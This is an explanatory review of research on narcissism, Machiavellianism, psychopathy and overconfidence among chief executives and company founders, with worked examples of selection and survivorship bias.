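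Two findings are fairly good evidence against the common objection that public relations departments wrote the profiles. If they had, executives at the same company should have similar profiles, but the profiles varied widely within companies. In a random sample of 50, only four background pictures showed the company's name, slogan or products.

Junge and colleagues used the measure to test whether narcissistic chief executives hire other narcissists and lose more senior colleagues. They report substantial but incomplete support for their predictions. If they are right about hiring, a narcissistic chief executive could gradually make the whole senior team more narcissistic, including their own likely successors.

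### Whether narcissists are good for a company

Researchers disagree about whether narcissistic chief executives improve their companies' results, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how they measure narcissism. Honsová and colleagues pooled 124 studies from 2007 to 2025. Narcissism had weak or even negative links with company performance when chief executives described themselves, and small positive links when other people rated them. Indirect measures gave mixed results, and the researchers suspect that some of these measures reflect something other than narcissism.

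*Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, concludes that the available data cannot show whether the overall effect of narcissism in chief executives is good or bad. Kraft (2022) argues more hopefully in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism* that narcissism may help performance by encouraging innovation. That could be true of some companies, but an average across studies is only as reliable as the measures those studies used.

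Asking people who know the chief executive avoids some of these problems. Tayan's *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?* describes a summer 2020 survey in which he and three colleagues had 182 company directors rate 179 chief executives on a shortened NPI. Among the public companies, those with more narcissistic chief executives had a median share return of 4% a year, against 27% for the rest. That gap is much larger than a personality trait is likely to cause. Directors who have watched their company's shares fall may remember the chief executive as more arrogant than they would have before the fall.

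In the same survey, chief executives whom directors rated as more narcissistic earned 2.1 times as much as the second-highest-paid executive, while the others earned 2.3 times as much. The more narcissistic ones were better paid, but so were their deputies. Two of the index's five original signs are based on the assumption that narcissistic chief executives earn more relative to their deputies than other chief executives do, which was not the case in this sample.

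### Whether narcissists are more likely to be chosen

None of this shows whether chief executives are unusually narcissistic. They might be if groups tend to pick narcissists as leaders. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, after correcting for measurement error. Most of the samples consisted of undergraduates, often in exercises where a group discusses a problem without an appointed leader and raters then judge who led. Among working adults, the correlation was 0.12.

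The correlation also seems to weaken as people get to know each other. It was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, though with so few samples the difference could be chance. In an earlier experiment, in which the same discussion groups met over several weeks, members at first described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, but by the end as hostile, arrogant and cold. Boards that appoint an outsider after a few interviews are judging mostly on early impressions, whereas companies that promote from within have had years to get to know the candidate.

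Grijalva and colleagues then asked whether it was narcissism that won people over, or only the outgoing manner that usually comes with it. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion had a correlation of 0.33 with emerging as a leader. The effect of narcissism among equally extraverted people, in standard deviations, is therefore:

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) = −0.03

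That is effectively zero. Of two equally outgoing candidates, the more narcissistic one has no advantage.

Selection still favours narcissists, even if nobody likes the narcissism itself, because groups that choose outgoing people will end up with more narcissists than they would by choosing at random. A selection process that gave less weight to talkativeness and social ease should therefore let through fewer narcissists, even if it never tried to measure narcissism.

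Once in charge, narcissists were no better or worse than other leaders on average. Narcissism correlated at 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own leadership, but at only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings. In six of the samples behind these figures, the leaders whom supervisors rated highest tended to have middling narcissism scores, though this pattern was slight and statistically significant in only two.

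Grijalva and colleagues also checked how strongly employers select for narcissism. If employers chose mainly narcissists, leaders' scores would bunch at the high end, but the variance among leaders was 97% of that in the questionnaire's reference data. This rules out only strong selection, because with a correlation of 0.16 and one person in ten becoming a leader, the variance would shrink by about 2%.

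Very few researchers have studied careers all the way up to chief executive. Rovelli and Curnis (2020), in *The perks of narcissism*, studied 172 people and found that highly narcissistic ones became chief executives sooner, in both family firms and other firms. ScienceAlert reports that the subjects were Italian chief executives, and that the researchers compared their NPI scores with their career histories. According to an article on Pocket, the highly narcissistic ones reached the position about 29% faster than an average candidate with similar qualifications.

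Everyone in that sample had already become a chief executive, so the study cannot show how narcissism affects the odds of becoming one. If narcissists either rise quickly or make enemies and get fired, those who reached the top would have risen fast even if narcissism reduced a typical manager's chance of getting there. The subjects also answered the questionnaire after becoming chief executives, and a quick promotion might well raise someone's opinion of themselves.

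Narcissism could plausibly speed promotion. According to PsyPost, Barbara Nevicka and Constantine Sedikides found that narcissistic employees act as if they already had power, and the two researchers think supervisors notice this and may later promote them. In one of their studies, however, supervisors only read a description of a narcissistic employee, and narcissism is much easier to recognise in a description than in a real person. Rovelli and Curnis told PsyPost that it would be valuable to learn whether the socially desirable side of narcissism, such as authority and self-sufficiency, or the manipulative side helps people rise.

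### Direct comparisons with other people

Tayan gives the most direct estimate of how common narcissism is among chief executives. Directors gave the typical chief executive a low narcissism score of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 18% of chief executives scored above 4. Tayan compares this with an estimate that 5% of the US population is narcissistic, and suggests that narcissism might be up to three times as common among chief executives.

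The 5% did not come from directors filling in the same questionnaire about ordinary people, so nobody knows which score on the directors' scale corresponds to it. The choice matters a great deal:

| Cut-off on the 7-point scale | Chief executives above it | Ratio to 5% of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.4 |

With the highest cut-off, chief executives look less narcissistic than the public. The directors who rated them may also have been too lenient, since directors usually help appoint the chief executive and see that person mostly in the boardroom, where a narcissist has good reason to behave well. Subordinates might have given higher scores for narcissism.

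The Mannheim experiment allows another comparison, although its designers were not looking for one. Both the online players and the German directors completed the NPI, the directors in translation. Their average scores were:

| Part of the NPI | 601 online participants | 97 managing directors |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and authority | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Self-sufficiency and self-admiration | 2.9 | 2.7 |
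| Superiority and arrogance | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Exploitation and entitlement | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Total (out of 37) | 12.1 | 13.6 |

The directors scored slightly higher overall than the online group, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap on leadership and authority is as large as the total gap, because the differences on the other three parts roughly cancel out. The NPI includes statements such as "I see myself as a good leader", and someone who has run a company for ten years can agree with that without being vain. The directors scored lower than the online group on exploitation and entitlement, which are closest to disregard for other people.

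The directors' scores also varied much less. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, about 6% of the online participants but about 1% of the directors would score above 25. Babiak found the reverse for psychopathy, with similar averages but more people at the extreme in the corporate sample.

These figures are only suggestive. The two groups mostly lived in different countries, the researchers found some of the directors through friends and colleagues, and few of the directors ran large organizations. People who volunteer for a university study may also be more modest than those who refuse. But if the same pattern held in big companies, a higher total score among chief executives would mostly reflect the authority that comes with the job. Researchers would need to report the parts of the questionnaire separately to find out whether more harmful traits also contributed.

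## Overconfidence among executives

Researchers who measure narcissism rarely check whether executives who think highly of themselves are right, but those who measure overconfidence have to.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three errors that earlier researchers had often treated as one:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that you did better than you did. A student who got three of ten quiz questions right but believes the score was five has made this error.
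- **Overplacement** is ranking yourself too high against others. A student makes this error by claiming the best score in a class of 30 when 15 classmates did better.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure of what you believe. If 100 students are each 90% sure that they scored below five, about ten of them should turn out to be wrong. If 20 are wrong, the group was too sure.

The first two errors often occur in opposite situations. Moore and Healy gave 82 students ten-question trivia quizzes. On the hard quizzes, the students got 0.71 questions right on average but believed they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they got 8.86 right and believed they had got 8.64. But people tend to think they are worse than others at hard tasks and better than others at easy ones.

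Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how well they did, and even less about how everyone else did. Their guesses about both therefore stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everyone scores nine. A typical person might guess eight for themselves and seven for the others, underestimating their own score but still wrongly ranking themselves above the rest.

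Running a large company is hard, so by this reasoning chief executives may well overestimate their results without thinking they are better than their rivals. Evidence of one kind of overconfidence therefore doesn't establish the others. The best-known research on chief executives measures overestimation by looking at what they do with their own money.

### Keeping stock options too long

Companies often pay chief executives partly in stock options. A typical option lets its holder buy a share at the price on the day of the grant, say $100, between about the fourth and the tenth year. If the share price rises to $140, the chief executive can use the option, sell the share and keep $40.

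An ordinary investor would usually do better to wait, because the price may rise further and other investments can balance the risk. But chief executives can't sell the options or bet against their own company's shares, and their job and reputation also depend on the company. A cautious chief executive should therefore take the $40 once the gain is large enough and invest it elsewhere. One who keeps waiting presumably expects the price to continue rising.

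Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, used this reasoning to classify the heads of 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. They refined the rule in *Who makes acquisitions?* (2008), using a standard model of when a cautious person should use an option and assuming that chief executives had two-thirds of their wealth in company shares. On this basis, a chief executive should use an option before its last year if the share price is at least 40% above the option price. They counted anyone who had ever failed to do so as overconfident. The exact threshold made little difference, because for the median option held into its last year, the share price was 253% above the option price, equivalent to a right to buy a $353 share for $100.

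The method does not detect overprecision. Options are worth more when the share price might swing widely, so a chief executive who underestimates the swings should, if anything, value options less and exercise them sooner.

### Investment and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate predicted that overconfident chief executives will invest too much when their company has cash, but may pass up good projects when it would have to issue shares. This is because people who overestimate their company also think its shares are undervalued. Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $10, and its chief executive believes they are worth $15. To raise $10 million, the company would have to sell a million shares, and the chief executive would believe that the sale cost existing shareholders nearly $5 million.

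As predicted, investment rose and fell more closely with cash flow under overconfident chief executives, most clearly in companies that depended on selling shares. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, found the same pattern in data from 1996 to 2012, though the effect was modest and came from companies with weak credit ratings or none. A second database, which covered the years of the financial crisis, showed no significant effect. Malmendier and Tate suggest that almost every company depended on its own cash in those years, which would hide the difference between overconfident chief executives and others.

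Companies with an overconfident chief executive made at least one acquisition in 16% of years, compared with 11% for other companies. Overconfident chief executives were especially likely to buy businesses in unrelated industries. In the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market if the chief executive was overconfident, and by 0.12% otherwise. Malmendier and Tate classed about 11% of the chief executives as overconfident, and attribute to them $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost around these announcements.

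Investors' first reactions can be wrong, and three days is too short to judge a merger. But if these chief executives were right about their deals, investors must have misjudged those deals in particular.

### Other reasons to keep the options

If the late holders were acting on inside information rather than overconfidence, they should have gained by waiting. On average, though, they would have earned slightly more by using their options a year earlier and investing the money in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The same was true for two, three, four and five years earlier. The one-year difference was small enough to be chance, but even breaking even was a poor result for people taking so much more risk than an index investor. When Malmendier and Tate separated the chief executives who had gained by waiting from those who had lost, only those who had lost were significantly more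 likely to make acquisitions, although the difference between the two groups could be chance.

**Signalling** means keeping the options to show investors that the company has good prospects. Investors reacted worse to these chief executives' deals, though they should have welcomed them if they believed the signal. The extra acquisitions also continued after the options had expired and could no longer serve as a signal.

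Chief executives have a good tax reason to delay exercising stock options, because they owe no tax on the gain until they do. But wanting to defer tax doesn't give them a reason to buy other companies.

An appetite for risk might explain both the waiting and the acquisitions, but it fits less well with the late holders' preference for paying in cash and for buying into unrelated industries, since diversifying spreads a company's risk. Procrastination is also an unlikely explanation, because more than two-thirds of the late holders made other trades in their personal holdings during the two years before the option's last year.

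**Loyalty** is harder to rule out. Some chief executives may feel that cashing in their options would betray the company, or fear that directors would see it that way. Malmendier and Tate did not test loyalty itself, but they did consider pressure from the board. Their results held when they compared different chief executives of the same company, whose board usually changed little, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence against some versions of this explanation. Loyalty does not obviously lead someone to overpay for an unrelated business, but a person devoted to making the company bigger might both keep the options and buy too many businesses.

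Malmendier and Tate got similar results with a measure based on how often newspapers called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "steady". This supports the earlier results, but journalists' descriptions may partly reflect a company's recent success, which is also a problem for the indirect measures of narcissism.

Overconfidence is a fairly good explanation for the average difference between late holders and others, but late holding is a much weaker way to count overconfident people. A chief executive can qualify only if the company pays in options and its share price has risen. The proportion who qualified rose from around 20% in the older data to around 40% after 1996, when companies were granting far more options. Results from two databases that should have identified the same people were also only moderately correlated, at 0.56.

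### How sure finance chiefs are

Overprecision is easier to measure, because researchers can ask for a range and later check whether the outcome fell within it. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), did this in 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011, mostly of chief financial officers of US companies. They asked respondents to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year and to give a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time.

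"Managerial Miscalibration" (2013) examines more than 13,300 forecasts in which financial executives gave a range they were 80% confident would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within the range 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%. Based on returns since 1950, a range would have to be about 42 points wide to cover 80% of years.

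Optimism does not explain the misses, since the market rose above the high figure about as often (33%) as it fell below the low one (30%). Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain them either. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked the finance chiefs how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half guessed within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who were further off were no more overprecise than the rest.

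The 13,300 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the period included the 2008 crash. Allowing for the overlap between forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of ranges that contained the true return is about 21% to 52%, still far below 80%. Even in the calmest years, only 59% of the ranges contained the true return.

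The chief financial officers who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, although Ben-David and colleagues could not show that this overconfidence was the cause.

Ordinary people are overconfident too. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) mentions laboratory studies in which people estimated how many eggs are produced in a year, or when the first hot air balloon flew. Moore and Healy report that in studies of this kind, ranges that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time do so less than half the time. Ben-David and colleagues found that the finance chiefs' results were similar to those of experiments, mostly with students, that asked for 80% ranges.

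There is no good evidence that finance chiefs are more overconfident than other people. The comparison is rough, because the students and the executives answered different questions, and next year's stock market may be harder to predict than egg production. But the executives do not seem to be less overconfident either, although they forecast for a living and other people's jobs depend on their decisions.

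### Promotion as a tournament

In 2008, Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor argued that overconfident people would be more common at the top if companies promoted whoever got the best results. As Ben-David and colleagues summarise the argument, overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while other managers end up in the middle.

A small simulation with invented numbers shows how this works. Imagine 10,000 managers who run similar divisions. Of these, 8,000 judge risks correctly. Their profits grow by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The other 2,000 take more risk than they realise. Their profits grow by only 3% on average, but with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each year the company promotes the tenth of the managers with the best results, and the winners compete again the next year. If results follow bell curves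 and luck starts afresh each year, the expected numbers are:

| Stage | Careful managers | Overconfident managers | Overconfident share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| After one promotion | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| After two | 57 | 43 | 43% |
| After three | 4 | 6 | 58% |

The overconfident managers are worse at the job on average, yet they end up with more than half of the top posts. In the first year, a manager needs profit growth of nearly 19% to be among the winners, which about 15% of the overconfident managers achieve, compared with 9% of the careful ones. Overconfident managers also produce about 410 of the 1,000 worst results that year. If the company fires the managers with the worst results, anyone who looks only at its senior ranks will see the risks that succeeded and miss those that failed.

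The advantage would disappear if the company averaged ten years of results before its first round of promotions. Luck would partly even out, and overconfident managers would win about 20% of the places, the same as their share of the staff. But few careers are long enough for three ten-year trials. An alert boss could also discount a good year that came from a risky bet, but the simulation leaves this out.

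The promotion tournament also rewards people who know exactly how much risk they are taking. A callous manager who knowingly risks other people's jobs has the same chance of a spectacular year as a sincere one who doesn't see the danger. A board therefore can't tell from a record of big wins which of the two it is about to promote.

If real companies worked like the simulation, senior executives should be clearly more overprecise than other people, but the finance chiefs were not. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because companies may choose finance chiefs partly for their caution. *Behavioral CEOs*, by Malmendier and Tate, offers some evidence for the theory, citing research showing that overconfident senior executives are more likely to become chief executive.

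Boards may have good reasons for choosing overconfident chief executives. A chief executive whose wealth is tied up in the company may be too afraid to take worthwhile risks, and Goel and Thakor argued that moderate overconfidence can offset that fear. Other studies have linked overconfidence to more successful innovation. Boards also seem to remove some extreme cases, since the most and least optimistic chief executives are more likely to be forced out than those in between.

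### Why good intentions are not enough

Many of the usual checks on executives are designed for people with bad motives. Boards pay chief executives in shares so that they gain only when the owners do, and regulators require companies to publish accounts so that executives can't hide what they know. Malmendier and Tate point out that a chief executive who wants the best for shareholders and hides nothing can still invest badly, and that paying them in shares does not correct the mistake. They recommend independent and vigilant directors, or enough debt to limit what an overconfident chief executive can spend.

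Suppose a plan would make a company's 5,000 employees much better off if it worked, but they would all lose their jobs if it failed, so it is worth trying only if the chance of failure is below 5%. The real chance is 10%. A callous chief executive might know that and go ahead anyway. A kind one who believed the chance was 2% would also go ahead, and would probably be more persuasive because the reassurances would be sincere. Directors who can refuse might stop either of them. Without such directors, the employees depend entirely on the chief executive's estimate, and someone who is sure of the 2% sees no reason to check it.

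## Dark traits and overconfidence among founders

Nobody has to appoint a founder, so founders often begin without directors who can refuse them. A manager who wants to become chief executive must impress a boss or a board, but anyone with an idea and some savings can start a company and run it from the first day. Self-selection should therefore matter more among founders than among hired executives.

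Whether founders have more dark traits than other people depends on who counts as a founder. There are four groups to keep apart:

- **People who say they want to start a business.** Many of those in the research are students.
- **People who have started one.** Most of them own very small firms.
- **People whose companies succeeded.** Researchers define success in several ways, from surviving to outselling competitors.
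- **Founders of very large technology companies.** No study seems to have tested them for dark traits directly.

Writers often use findings about students who want to run a business to explain the founders of very large companies, though the two groups may have little in common. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship*, reviewed 23 studies that had collected data on narcissism. Eleven used students or employees as subjects, and 20 relied on self-reports. Two of the largest, which covered 74,506 crowdfunding campaigns between them, inferred narcissism from pronouns such as "I" and "me", a measure that most researchers who study chief executives have dropped.

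One project covers three of the four groups. Leung, Franken and colleagues (2021), in *Narcissism and entrepreneurship*, analysed questionnaires from 4,798 people in the Netherlands, France and Japan. Their main correlations were:

| What they compared with narcissism | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to start a business | 182 Dutch students | 0.23 |
| Wanting to start a business | 410 Dutch students | 0.11 |
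| Wanting to start a business | 228 Dutch students | 0.15 |
| Being an entrepreneur, not an employee | 2,036 Dutch adults | 0.03 |
| Being an entrepreneur, not an employee | 1,024 Dutch adults | -0.06 |
| Number of staff | 257 French owners | 0.03 |
| Number of staff | 340 Japanese owners | 0.02 |
| Turnover | 257 French owners | -0.02 |
| Turnover | 340 Japanese owners | 0.07 |
| Believing the business does better than its main competitor | 257 French owners | 0.22 |

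Narcissism is correlated with people wanting to start a business and believing that their business is doing well, but it is almost unrelated to whether they own a business or how large it is.

### People who want to start a business

Even the link between narcissism and wanting to start a business is small. If both follow bell curves and the correlation is 0.15, about 55% of people with above-average narcissism will have above-average interest in starting a business, compared with 45% of everyone else.

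The less harmful side of narcissism seems to account for most of its link with interest in starting a business. In the two student samples where Leung and colleagues could separate the parts of the questionnaire, this interest had correlations of 0.28 and 0.14 with the leadership and authority part. The correlations with the entitlement and exploitation part were -0.03 and 0.08, and either could be due to chance. A study of 385 business students in the review by Liu and colleagues also found that students who wanted admiration were more interested in starting a business, while those with hostile, rivalrous narcissism were less interested.

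Machiavellianism may both attract people to starting a business and make them less suited to it. *Bright or dark, vain or villainous?* (Hanson, Valentine and Shultz, 2023) found that more Machiavellian young adults were more interested in starting a business than otherwise similar people. But they scored lower on a combined measure of self-belief, initiative, improvisation, resilience and perseverance, and people who score low on that measure tend to be less interested in starting one.

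Hanson and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Katrina Brownell, Jeffery McMullen and Ernest O'Boyle as a sign that the links between dark traits and entrepreneurial ambition are more complex than earlier studies suggested. In *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?*, a short research summary for general readers, Brownell reports that all three dark triad traits attract people to entrepreneurship but only narcissism is associated with better results. Brownell suggests that some people start companies to control others as well as to be free of a boss, and that the work suits the more Machiavellian and psychopathic among them less well than they expected.

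Studies of working adults avoid relying on students, but they do not always measure anything closer to founding a company. In *Individual differences in entrepreneurial tendencies*, López-Núñez, Esteban-Gonzalo and colleagues (2025) gave 591 working adults a questionnaire about how entrepreneurial they were. Being male, being self-employed, openness to experience, conscientiousness and narcissism together explained 41% of the differences in their scores. Narcissism alone must explain less than that, and people who think highly of themselves may simply rate themselves as more entrepreneurial.

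Psychopathy is not among the five, but Petrova (2026), in *Narcissism and psychopathy linked to entrepreneurial mindsets*, reports that people with higher psychopathy scores also described themselves as more entrepreneurial. These findings are compatible. If psychopathic people in the sample were more often male or more narcissistic, psychopathy could correlate with entrepreneurial tendencies without improving a prediction that already used sex and narcissism.

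Surveys of people who intend to start a business avoid survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who lasted, because the respondents haven't started yet. But many of them never will, so these surveys may mostly identify people who like to picture themselves as founders, and narcissists probably enjoy picturing themselves that way.

### People who have started one

Entrepreneurs and employees hardly differed in narcissism in the Dutch data, although entrepreneurs should be more narcissistic if narcissists are keener to start businesses. After Leung and colleagues allowed for other differences between the two groups, entrepreneurs were very slightly more narcissistic in the larger sample and no different in the smaller one.

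Narcissists may talk about starting businesses more than they actually start them, or they may start more businesses and lose them sooner. If narcissists started twice as many businesses as other people but each lasted half as long, a survey on any given day would find the usual proportion of narcissists among business owners. A survey that questions people only once cannot rule out either explanation.

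How participants were recruited may also have hidden a difference. Both Dutch samples came through a company that offers coaching and tests to people interested in entrepreneurship, so many of the employees may have been thinking of leaving to start a business. A general-population sample, like the one in *The Dark Tetrad in Entrepreneurship* (2026), is better suited to the comparison.

Entrepreneurs scored higher on narcissism than chief executives who had not founded their companies (a correlation of 0.31), but the two groups may not be comparable. The chief executives came from a separate survey of small and medium-sized firms, in which 96% of respondents were men and the average age was 51. Adjusting for such differences reduced the correlation to 0.13. Employees scored about the same as entrepreneurs, which implies that these chief executives were also less narcissistic than ordinary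 employees. That is hard to reconcile with evidence that narcissists are slightly more likely to become leaders. If the difference is real, it may be because hired chief executives need the approval of people who dislike narcissists, while founders do not.

Stronger evidence comes from research that did not use dark-trait questionnaires. In *Smart and Illicit* (2017), Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein used data that followed Americans from youth into working life. They separated owners of incorporated businesses from other self-employed people, many of whom work alone in a trade. An incorporated business is legally distinct from its owner and better suited to growth. As teenagers, the people who later ran incorporated businesses scored higher on aptitude tests, had higher self-esteem and broke more rules than others.

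Because the rule-breaking came first, running a business can't have caused it, a possibility that none of the one-off surveys can rule out. Survivorship bias is also less of a problem, since the data include people who never started a business or whose business failed, though they could miss a firm that opened and closed between two interviews. It is less clear what the result shows about dark traits, because teenagers break rules out of boldness, boredom or a wish to impress their friends, as well as out of indifference to the people they hurt. The future owners stood out for combining high ability with rule-breaking, which is at least as consistent with boldness as with callousness.

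### People whose companies succeeded

Self-reported performance is the main difficulty in research on success. In Leung and colleagues' study of French business owners, the more narcissistic owners were more likely to say that they were outperforming their main competitor, but they didn't have more staff or higher revenue. This looks like overplacement. The firms averaged fewer than five employees, and perhaps the narcissists had better margins or happier customers. But a researcher who had asked only for the owners' opinions would have concluded that narcissism helps a business.

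The largest study of dark traits among founders relied on the owners' opinions. In *Lions, Bees, and Chameleons*, Sawang, Alshibani and Ng (2025) analysed 28,853 "active entrepreneurs" in 53 countries, all from a survey of university students. More than half were under 25, and fewer than 3% had more than ten employees. The researchers used a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar answers to sort them into three types, which they named after animals. The shares in the table are derived from the proportions of men and of different family backgrounds in each group.

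| | Lions | Bees | Chameleons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate share of students | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Machiavellianism | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Narcissism | 3.3 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Wanting to beat competitors | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Wanting to help a community | 3.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Wanting to improve the world | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Own rating of business performance, compared with Lions | 0 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

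The Chameleons had by far the highest scores on all three dark traits and rated their businesses' performance highest. Sawang and colleagues think this suggests that adaptability and self-promotion can help a business succeed, though they warn that respondents may have overrated themselves.

The Chameleons' other answers give a further reason for doubt. They said they lacked remorse and exploited others, but they also said they wanted to help their community and improve the world, nearly as strongly as the Bees did. Some people may hold both attitudes, but anyone who tends to choose high numbers regardless of the question would also end up among the Chameleons, and would give their own business a high number too. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of how many founders are psychopathic.

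Students reported their performance by comparing their sales, market share, profits and job creation with those of competitors over three years. A student with a part-time online shop may not know what competitors earn. *The mediating role of entrepreneurial social identity* (2025) found that narcissism was associated with entrepreneurial success in Hungary, but it used the Hungarian part of the same survey, so it is not independent support.

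*The Triad Divided* (Brownell, Quinn and Bolinger, 2024) reports two studies of new companies. Companies performed better when their founders had moderate levels of Machiavellianism or psychopathy than when they had very low or very high levels. Higher narcissism was associated with better performance across its whole range. These differences seemed to arise partly because team members shared more of what they knew under some founders than under others.

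In USC Marshall's *Is Being a Narcissist Good for Entrepreneurial Profitability and Growth?*, Brownell explains that a founder with some psychopathic traits may keep going without absorbing everyone else's stress, but one with extreme traits becomes openly aggressive and exploitative, and the mistreatment spreads through the team. Narcissists may identify with the company so closely that they protect it by treating the team well. Brownell adds that narcissism in founders was linked to poor performance in established firms. If so, a trait that helped someone build a company could harm it once it had grown.

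"Moderate" here means the middle of the scores on a questionnaire, not halfway to the clinical threshold for psychopathy. A founder whom colleagues find alarming may well be past the point where the trait helps.

In 2026, Brownell published a study of whether 52 new venture teams survived, an outcome that is harder to exaggerate than performance. The data came from the 52 lead founders and 198 team members and were collected at more than one time. Teams were more likely to survive when their founders scored higher on narcissism and less likely when they scored higher on psychopathy. Burnout among members helped explain both results. Machiavellianism had no simple relationship with burnout, but a later analysis suggested that members burned out more under founders with very low or very high scores.

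This is better evidence than a founder's own opinion, but 52 teams is a small sample. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 would run from about 0.03 to 0.53. The U-shaped pattern for Machiavellianism is especially uncertain because Brownell looked for it only after the original prediction failed.

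In *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (2023), Paul McCarthy and colleagues used software to infer founders' general personality traits from their Twitter posts instead of asking them questions. Successful founders seemed more adventurous, more energetic and less modest than other people, but did not all have the same personality type. Low modesty is close to narcissism, but the method did not measure callousness. Founders also post for an audience of customers and investors, and success may have made some of them less modest.

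### How survivorship can make a harmful trait look useful

Most research on successful founders includes only businesses that are still running. This can hide the harm a trait does, or even make the trait look beneficial.

Suppose that 1,000 highly callous founders and 1,000 other founders start companies, and that a fifth of each group has a very good product. Callousness drives staff away, so it lowers every company's chance of survival. But a very good product makes up for some of the damage. With invented survival rates, the result might be:

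| | Callous founders | Other founders |
|---|---|---|
| Very good products at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, still running | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Ordinary products at the start | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, still running | 80 (10%) | 320 (40%) |
| All companies still running | 200 | 480 |
| Share of survivors with very good products | 60% | 33% |

A researcher who surveyed the surviving founders would find that the callous ones had better products and probably higher sales. Callousness would appear to help, although in this example it hurt companies of both kinds. The survey would also underestimate how common callousness is among people who start companies, since callous founders make up half of the original group but only 29% of the survivors.

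Survivorship bias could explain the high performance ratings of the Chameleons, all of whom were still running a business when they took part. It could also affect the curves that Brownell and colleagues found, because the most extreme founders may have failed before anyone could study them. The 2026 study of teams is less vulnerable because survival was the outcome it measured, but it still left out teams that broke up before the research began.

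Narcissists may also be more likely to succeed eventually because they try more often. Leung and colleagues cite research suggesting that narcissistic entrepreneurs learn less from failure but are more likely to start again. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who tries three times has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. Narcissists would then be more common among successful founders even if they were no better at running a company. Investors and employees would bear the losses from the failed attempts.

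### How overconfident founders are

The evidence that founders are overconfident is stronger than the evidence that they are callous. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg reported that a third of the new business owners they surveyed put their odds of success at ten in ten. If even one in twenty of those owners failed, they were overconfident as a group.

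Selection could make the owners overconfident as a group even if their personalities were ordinary. Suppose 900 people each have a business idea with a 50% chance of success, and their guesses about this chance are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, so that the average guess is correct. If only those who guess more than 60% go ahead, 300 people will start businesses, and they will put their chances at 70% on average. Their average is 20 points too high because the people with lower guesses stayed in their jobs. Owners may also convince themselves that they will succeed after giving up a salary, since doubt is unpleasant when it is too late to turn back.

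The researchers surveyed new owners, whose businesses could still fail, so the answers include the confidence of people who would turn out to be wrong. If the researchers had waited ten years and asked the remaining owners how sure they had been, they would have missed most of the mistaken forecasts because those owners' businesses would have closed, and "ten in ten" would have looked like good judgement.

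Founders who run large public companies seem more overconfident than CEOs hired by boards. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared the two groups at large US companies in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (2017). Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to issue profit forecasts that turned out too high. They were also more likely to keep valuable stock options when a cautious person would have cashed them in.

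The profit forecasts are the most convincing of these measures because the researchers could compare them with actual profits. Cheerful language may be a matter of style, and founders may have more reason than hired managers to feel that cashing in their options would be disloyal.

Survivorship could bias this comparison in either direction. Founders who still run a large company have usually seen several risky decisions pay off, which could make them more confident than when they started. But investors may already have replaced the founders whose confidence lost the most money, in which case founders in general would be more overconfident than those who remain. Either way, founders who run large companies seem to need someone to check their forecasts more than hired chief executives do, and their record of success may make people less willing to do so.

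### Founders of very large technology companies

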